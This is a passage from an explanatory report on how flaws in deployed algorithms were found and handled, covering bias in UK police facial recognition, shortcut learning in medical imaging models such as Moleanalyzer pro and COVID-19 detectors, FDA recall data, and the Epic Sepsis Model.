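Whether the forces were right to complain depends on how many of the lost leads were good. At the 2024 rate of about 21,000 searches a month, by POST's figures, the higher threshold would have left nearly 9,000 more searches a month with no result. On the laboratory's clear photographs, moving from the lowest threshold tested to the highest lost only 8% of true matches. If real searches lost true matches at the same rate, nearly all the missing leads were false. But security-camera pictures are worse, and some of the missing leads must have pointed to real suspects. A count of confirmed leads before and after the change would have helped to settle the question, but the published accounts give only the number of searches that returned somebody.

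The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. That rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. At 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The Home Office said the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

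The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In a statement from their association, the APCC, two elected police and crime commissioners concluded that forces had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

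The police database also ran an outdated version of Cognitec's program, 5.5, while the company was selling 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. Nobody has published the same test on the newer version to confirm this, but if Cognitec is right, it had a fix that its customer had not installed.

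### The replacement and the inspection

The Home Office decided to change suppliers. Its other *Summary* (2025), on the replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia, reports that the laboratory found settings at which the algorithm searches accurately with no significant difference between groups. That result applies to those particular settings, and the same document allows the police to consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". They could therefore respond to a shortage of leads by changing the settings, as they did in 2024.

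A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there is no difference. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's program returned false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white people, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to be statistically significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can easily miss a gap that would affect many people in 300,000 searches a year.

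In December 2025 the Home Office expected to try the new algorithm in operation early in 2026. By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised that forces could start to adopt the algorithm "from next year", more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

Meanwhile the police relied on people to catch the software's mistakes. They reissued training and guidance, and the Home Office said it was confident that these protected the public. In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. He had never visited the city, which is about 100 miles away, and he said the man in the footage was noticeably younger. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for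 burglary* reports that police held him for almost ten hours.

*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould (2026), adds that Choudhury had no convictions. His photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was taken more than four years before the burglary. Gould is arguing his client's case, but an officer could have checked the photograph's age and the distance between the cities in minutes. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data-protection, human-rights and equality law.

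Inspectors found that his case fitted a wider pattern. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation. After the laboratory's results came out, the Home Office asked the same inspectorate to examine how forces used them. According to CaraComp's summary of the findings, published in November 2026, some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The two figures may not count quite the same searches, but the higher rate gives no sign that the higher threshold was restored.

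### The police case

Police and ministers point to arrests that officers would not otherwise have made. The evidence is strongest for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were true, and they led to 962 arrests. That share of true alerts, above 99%, is far higher than for most tools in this field, partly because a watchlist is much shorter than a national database.

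False alerts still occur. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London, told Wilding and Boffey that officers detained him for 30 minutes after the cameras misidentified him, and he took the police force to court. But ten false alerts from millions of scanned faces is a low rate, and an officer at the scene can often correct the mistake quickly.

The Home Office also credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months, including those of suspects in rape and kidnap cases. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are some evidence that the cameras help, but the fall in crime is weak evidence without a comparison with similar areas. In a 2025 Home Office survey, 64% of the public supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it.

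Searches of old footage can help solve crimes with no witnesses and identify missing or dead people. A force that gave them up would go back to officers' memories and public appeals, which also produce wrong names and have no error rate that anyone can audit. It is more useful to argue about checks and thresholds, which police have sometimes chosen badly despite good intentions. Essex Police said it would set the match threshold on its live cameras at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a campaign group's objection that the number came from a test of another company's algorithm. Different algorithms score matches on different scales, so Essex could not learn from that test how 0.6 would work on its own system. The force later paused its cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias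 problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### New rules

The EU AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Britain has no law specific to the technology, so its courts have applied general laws. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the vendor's assurances were not sufficient and the force had not done enough itself to find out whether its software was biased.

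The data-protection regulator has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Acceptance is an early step towards a fix, and the regulator was still following up in 2026.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced a law of its own. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to enforce them. Police forces could use only technology that independent testers had checked for bias by age, sex and race. If a force broke the rules, the new body could ask a court to stop it from using the technology. Shops would get a separate legal code.

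William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how anyone would enforce the code for businesses and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He also asked who would judge whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable. In October 2024 the police chiefs made that judgement, and the public learned of it from journalists 14 months later.

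## Shortcuts in medical imaging models and products

Many of the best-known findings of flaws in medical imaging AI concern models that researchers had trained themselves and no hospital was using, so there was no vendor. These studies examine *shortcuts*, features that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease, such as a pen mark beside a mole. Tests of products on sale are rarer. In one of them, pen marks more than tripled the false alarms of a German program that assesses moles. The maker's manual now tells doctors not to use the program near markings, but no one seems to have published a re-audit of the problem.

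### How a model learns a shortcut

Most of the models in these studies are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes an image through many layers of calculation and produces a probability, for example that the patient has pneumonia. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets them roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect thousands of images and attach a label to each, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".
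2. The network produces a probability for an image.
3. A training program compares the probability with the label and changes the weights slightly, in whichever direction makes the error smaller.
4. The program repeats this with all the images, many times over.
5. Developers test the finished network on images they had set aside.

This procedure does not distinguish signs of disease from anything else in the picture. For instance, X-ray technicians place a small metal marker beside the patient to show left or right. If one ward's marker appears mostly on images of sick patients, training strengthens the weights that respond to the marker, because they reduce the error. The marker is also easier to detect than the disease, because it is bright and sharp and always looks the same, while early pneumonia may be a faint haze.

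The final test does not expose the problem, because the test images usually come from the same hospital as the training images. The same technicians used the same markers on the same kinds of patients, so the shortcut still produces right answers. Overfitting, a better-known fault, is easier to catch because an overfitted model has in effect memorized its training images and does badly on any new ones. A model with a shortcut does well on new images until they come from somewhere the marker means something else.

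### Models that recognized the hospital

Doctors had known for decades that a test can perform worse in a new place, but by 2018 nobody had checked whether this was true of neural networks that read X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested this in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to find pneumonia using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

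Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also applied the pneumonia label whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

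With a difference that large, the hospital itself is a good clue. Suppose that a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. About 91% of the images with pneumonia in those two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. The AUROC follows from the possible pairs of a case and a non-case:

- In 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH, and the program ranks them correctly.
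- In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital. The scores tie, which counts as half right.
- In the other 2%, the program ranks the pair the wrong way round.

A program that uses no information about the lungs would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861.

Their real networks produced these AUROC values:

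| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an excellent score of 0.931 on a mixture of their images, but within either hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients in different hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor who already knows which hospital the patient is in. The drop in Indiana would have meant many more false alarms in practice. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia in Indiana, compared with 29% in the mixed test.

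The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It could identify the hospital from the metal markers, but also from most other regions of the image taken separately. Cropping out the markers would not have hidden the source, since scanners, image processing and file compression can all leave traces.

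These comparisons alone could not prove that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the hospitals also differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and changed only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of the NIH's had pneumonia, the shortcut raised the AUROC to 0.899 in the usual test, on images from the same two hospitals, but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

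Indiana's collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the figures for it are rough. The drop in performance on outside images was statistically significant in only three of the five main comparisons. A model can also perform nearly as well at another hospital if the patients and equipment are similar in the ways that matter.

Developing a model for a single hospital does not remove the risk either. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A neural network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could use the scanner type as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images manually.

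### Models that recognized the treatment

A shortcut can also come from medical care, in which case a test at another hospital may not reveal it. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. X-rays taken afterwards show the tube clearly, and the patient's report may still mention the pneumothorax.

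In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH collection to reproduce a well-known published model. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

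The network's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictive value was 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. The overall AUROC of 0.87 was close to the published model's and would not have raised concern by itself. The network did better on patients whose doctors had already diagnosed and treated the collapsed lung, a condition that is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it isn't.

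The NIH labels made this hard to see because they recorded that a patient had a pneumothorax but not whether it had been treated. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels came from the text of radiology reports and that nobody had verified them image by image.

An average can also hide poor results that have causes other than shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, for which a second opinion would be most useful.

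"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to find subgroups on which a model performs poorly. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images, which is slow and misses any subgroup they did not think of. A radiologist can study the model's errors, as in the pneumothorax case, but may overlook a rare pattern. Or a program can cluster images by how the network processes them, and a person can then inspect the clusters with many errors. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 84% of a cluster with few errors and 17% of a cluster with many. The same program did not separate the subgroups usefully on a collection of bone X-rays.

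Chest drains later helped to explain a difference in accuracy between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested pneumothorax models on two public datasets in which the share of patients with drains differed by sex. Performance differed significantly between men and women with the original distribution of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the groups by drains. A developer who saw only the gap might have collected more images of the group with worse results, as the face software companies did, and left the main cause in place.

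All of these studies, and much of the latest work, used research models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, from November 2026, examined general-purpose and medically adapted models that combine images with text, including MedGemma and MedVLM-R1. It found that good average accuracy could hide a collapse on particular findings. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that differences in illness could not be mistaken for differences in the model's accuracy. They also repeated their main result on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, which avoids relying on unreliable labels.

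### COVID-19 detectors

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, researchers wanted models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays, partly because laboratory tests were scarce. They had few images of COVID-19 patients, so many teams combined those they could find in online collections with older images of other patients from a different source. Because all the images with the disease came from one source and the rest from another, models could use any difference between the sources as an almost perfect shortcut to the diagnosis.

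DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way several published studies had. They used 408 COVID-19 images from a public collection that drew on figures in scientific papers and other websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

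DeGrave and colleagues then examined which parts of the images the networks were using. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without, leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the second patient rose about a millionfold, far more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

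More careful data collection helped less than the researchers had expected. They also trained networks on COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 images from the same Spanish region, and these networks again did well on images from the collection they were trained on and badly on images from the other collection. Simpler networks had the same weakness.

DeGrave and colleagues also found a limit to external validation. A network can detect a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front or back, at almost any hospital. If COVID-19 patients at both hospitals are more often men, for example, a network could use sex to predict the disease and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. External testing is still worth doing, since it exposed the worst failure here, but a good result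 does not prove that a model relies on signs of disease in the lungs.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Allen School (2021), the announcement by the University of Washington's computer science school, said the models studied had been "recently put forward as potential tools". None was a hospital product, so there was no version for a vendor to correct or a hospital to install. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review from about a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason. Doctors seem to have avoided harm from these detectors mostly because few were fit to use.

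Researchers did respond by working on the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts in a collection before anyone builds a model with it. These networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish COVID-19 images. The shortcut in their Spanish data probably came from pairing those images with a separate collection, or else was of a kind that the networks were not trained to detect.

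### Ink marks and Moleanalyzer pro

FotoFinder Systems, a company in Bavaria, sells the Moleanalyzer pro software to dermatologists. They photograph a mole through a magnifying lens and can use the software to score it between 0 and 1. A higher score means the mole looks more like the skin cancers in the training images. The software labels moles that score 0.5 or higher as conspicuous, and the dermatologist may decide to remove such a mole and send it to a laboratory.

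Dermatologists often draw on the skin with violet ink to mark a mole for surgery. Suspicious moles are the ones they mark, so ink could easily have become a sign of cancer in the training data. Julia Winkler, a dermatologist at Heidelberg University Hospital, and her colleagues tested this in 2018. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports what happened when they photographed the same 130 moles without ink and with it, and then cropped the ink out of the second set of pictures. Of the moles, 23 were melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and 107 were benign. In counts, the results were these:

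| | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

All three tests used the same moles, so the ink must account for most of the 41 additional false alarms. Maps of the influential pixels also highlighted the blue marks. The likely harm was unnecessary surgery. Nothing suggests that ink made the software miss cancers, although a test with only 23 melanomas provides much less evidence about sensitivity.

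AUROC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, which preserved much of their ranking.

Cropping worked even better than leaving the ink off, perhaps because it also removed other distracting material around the mole. Any dermatologist could crop images without waiting for a fix from FotoFinder. The researchers recommended avoiding ink in images meant for the software.

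The second test concerned scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture to show size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars in six manufacturers' styles to pictures of 130 moles, again 107 benign and 23 malignant. Without a bar, the software's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the software flagged every benign mole. One bar lowered the AUROC to 0.520, hardly better than chance, so changing the threshold could not have fixed the result in that case.

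FotoFinder had probably changed the network between the two studies. The 2019 study describes training on more than 120,000 images and the 2021 study on more than 150,000, and the results for unmarked moles differ slightly. Irrelevant marks still affected the software after the additional training data, although nobody reported testing the newer network with ink.

### What FotoFinder changed

FotoFinder does not seem to have replied publicly to either study, though the list of research on its website includes the second one, the scale-bar paper. The company's actions have to be inferred from its documents.

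In its manual for version 6.1, FotoFinder (2024) tells doctors not to use the score within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)", or on hairy skin. This matches the ink study's advice, but the company could have written such a rule without reading the study, and the 2024 edition gives no reason for it. The manual also lists requesting a score for an image with body hair or a visible tattoo as a foreseeable misuse by doctors, which implies the software will still score an image that breaks the rules.

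The manual does not list scale bars among the situations in which doctors should not use the score. It describes a FotoFinder lens with a scale engraved on its glass tube. The scale appears in the picture, and according to the manual, doctors can use it for calibration and image analysis, though they should treat the score "with reservations" after manual calibration. These engraved scales may affect the software less than the digital bars in the 2021 study, but a doctor who follows the instructions could score the sort of image that Winkler and colleagues warned against.

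FotoFinder also added a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. FotoFinder says on its product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, that the heatmap helps doctors see whether artifacts may have influenced the result. The researchers had used a similar map to trace the false alarms to ink. The heatmap does not correct the score, and only customers of the online version have it. If clinics run the software on their own computers, FotoFinder's support staff would have to install any correction at each clinic separately.

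The company's documents therefore contain a warning and a diagnostic aid, but no evidence that the software itself now handles ink correctly. Under the definition used for the other cases, a warning is a fix only if doctors follow it and false alarms fall as a result, and nobody seems to have measured either.

In a second warning, the manual's instructions exclude patients with Fitzpatrick skin type IV or darker from the score, because FotoFinder has not assessed its performance on them. The company trained the network on types I to III, the group that Gender Shades called "lighter". The warning is more honest than selling the score for everybody, but it leaves patients with darker skin without whatever benefit the product provides, so it is closer to a partial withdrawal than to a fix.

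A later study by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested Moleanalyzer pro for a different weakness. The researchers took 2,744 pictures of 385 skin lesions, changing the zoom, rotating the camera or just retaking the picture. On the first picture of each lesion, the software had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. In 7.5% of the later pictures, its classification of the lesion changed from benign to malignant or the reverse. The researchers called the software highly robust overall but advised against relying on it alone. They did not test ink or scale bars. They used zoom settings of 30× and 40×, but the 2024 manual specifies 20× for the score, so doctors who follow that manual might see fewer changes.

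NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, reviewed version 3.4 of Moleanalyzer pro. The review's *Regulatory information* dates from after March 2022, at least two years after the ink study. By then, the British device regulator had reported no safety issues with the product, though it did question its European safety marking. The product was then in Class I, the lowest risk class. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as Class IIa, which involves an outside assessment. New European rules have moved much diagnostic software into higher classes, so the change may have had nothing to do with the research.

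### How a flaw reaches the American regulator

FotoFinder's manual tells doctors to report safety incidents to the company and to their national authority. The United States relies on a similar system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyzes medical images because it counts as a medical device, unlike some software that makes predictions from health records. TechTarget reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025.

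Most of them took a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing, which means following new patients as doctors use the device. A manufacturer can instead test its software on stored images. If these resemble the training images, the test can miss a shortcut just as the developer's own test did.

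After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns of problems mainly through adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices do not have to. Patients and staff can report voluntarily.

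This system suits devices that break. If a scanner stops during an operation, the staff notice and can say when it happened and which patient was affected. A shortcut produces a higher error rate in one group of patients, and each mistake looks like the errors any diagnostic test makes.

Suppose that a hypothetical product misses 10% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 40% in patients without one. Among 100 patients with collapsed lungs, 80 of whom have drains, it misses eight with drains and eight without. Someone who reads reports of all 16 misses may see nothing odd, because the two groups are equal in number. To see the pattern, the reader must also know that only 20 of the 100 patients had no drain, and incident reports leave out the patients for whom the software was right. The product has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense either, and it would meet a manufacturer's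 claim that it detects 84% of collapsed lungs.

Doctors' oversight makes reports even rarer. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites American Medical Association guidance that AI should not operate without a health professional's oversight. If a radiologist catches something the software missed, there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may record a human error. False alarms like those ink caused are even less likely to be reported, because removing a harmless mole looks like ordinary caution.

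A researcher who has both the software's output and the patients' diagnoses can find such an error by comparing groups, as Winkler and Oakden-Rayner did. But the manufacturer does not have to publish a response to a journal article or a voluntary report.

### What the recall figures include

A recall is the strongest public sign that a manufacturer has acted. The term is broader in American device regulation than in the EU AI Act, because it covers fixing a device where it is, for instance with a software update, as well as taking it back. Companies start most of these recalls themselves.

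*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Yale, looked at recalls of AI devices that the FDA had authorized up to November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of the 950 devices (about 6%) had been recalled at least once, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function.

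A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. The spokesperson did not dispute them, and the study used public FDA data on devices and recalls.

The leading cause of recalls, "diagnostic or measurement error", is a wide category. It could include a programming mistake that gives the wrong size for a tumour, which a radiologist can check with a ruler on the screen, as well as poor accuracy in one group of patients. The published totals do not separate the two, so they do not show whether systematic errors are being noticed or how often a shortcut or an unequal error rate led to a recall. The low recall rate could mean that 94% of the devices work well or that few people have looked for faults in them.

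More usefully, the study found that recalls were concentrated among devices without clinical validation. Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins professor and one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. The comparison between validated and unvalidated devices is better evidence than that figure, because most AI devices that have not been recalled probably also lack clinical trials. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* examined 903 AI devices and also found that those with missing information on clinical studies had a higher chance of recall. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high as others, although the margin of error was wide (0.97 to 10.71) and just includes no difference.

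Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. According to TechTarget, most of the recalls in the *JAMA Health Forum* study involved publicly traded companies. Such companies may sell to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to notice a fault, and may have larger complaints departments. Part of the difference could therefore reflect how often people detect faults rather than how often devices have them.

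The researchers nevertheless proposed that the FDA require tests on people before a device goes on sale, or encourage companies to keep studying it afterwards. Dai suggested instead "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). An expiry date would require the manufacturer to show that the device works, whereas at present outsiders have to find the flaw. Its value would depend on the evidence the FDA accepted. A trial could repeat the mistake in Zech's mixed test if it took place at the hospitals that supplied the training images, or the mistake with the chest drains if it reported one average for all collapsed lungs.

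### Planned updates and newer guidance

If a manufacturer finds a shortcut and wants to retrain its network, it normally needs to submit a new application to the FDA when the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This takes time and money, and hospitals continue to use the old version in the meantime. The FDA now lets manufacturers arrange some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

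The FDA finalized guidance on these plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget says the recommendations are non-binding and meant to simplify the process for AI devices. If a manufacturer already knows of a flaw, a plan could shorten the wait between a finding and a fix. Plans are less useful for unforeseen flaws because they cover only the changes and tests the manufacturer thought to include. A plan that allowed retraining on X-rays from more hospitals could help with the fault Zech found. But unless it also required separate results for patients with and without a drain, the updated network could pass every test and still miss patients without one, who most need a diagnosis.

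The FDA followed this in January 2025 with draft guidance on AI devices in general, which Healthcare Brew says covers the data and documentation manufacturers need to show safety and effectiveness. Better documentation would help a hospital see where a model's training images came from and whether its own patients resemble the patients in those images. But the draft does not bind manufacturers, and documents filed with new applications do not help with devices already in hospitals.

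## The Epic Sepsis Model and its replacement

More than half of American hospitals use electronic patient record software from Epic Systems. Epic also supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Epic released a new model in 2022, whereas FotoFinder seems to have dealt with similar problems mainly through warnings in a manual. Independent tests have found Epic's new model more accurate, but each hospital had to install it, and three years after the release more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

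### Sepsis and the first model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, from the health news site STAT. Antibiotics and fluids work best when patients get them early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the first signs are vague, and no single test can confirm the diagnosis. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that doctors still miss a lot of patients with sepsis.

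Epic built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits and hospital stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model generally in 2018, though a Colorado hospital group already had a licence in 2017. The model uses about 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and earlier illnesses.

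Its method is penalized logistic regression. The model multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of sepsis = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

"Penalized" means that training discourages large weights, so that the model does not rely too heavily on chance patterns in the training data. Every hospital received the same weights. The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes.

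Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own. At two public hospitals in Houston, a score of 6 triggers a pop-up that interrupts the next doctor or nurse to open the patient's chart, so nobody sees the warning until someone opens the chart. Other hospitals use less intrusive alerts, such as a flag on a list of patients.

An early test of the model had mixed results. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays at the five Colorado hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. However, the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. The hospitals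 did not run the model in their emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised an alert in 6,971 stays overall.

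Per 1,000 hospital stays, rounded to whole numbers, that comes to:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The figure of eight counts only the first alert for each patient, and a score that stays high can trigger more alerts.

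The researchers also asked whether the model found patients whom doctors were overlooking. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays. A warning could be most useful for these patients, but the hospital would have had to look into 38 flagged patients to find each one.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. It said attending doctors and nurses could use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. Epic also said staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

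The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital used it for alerts. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of missed cases, which was already two-thirds. It also could not have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

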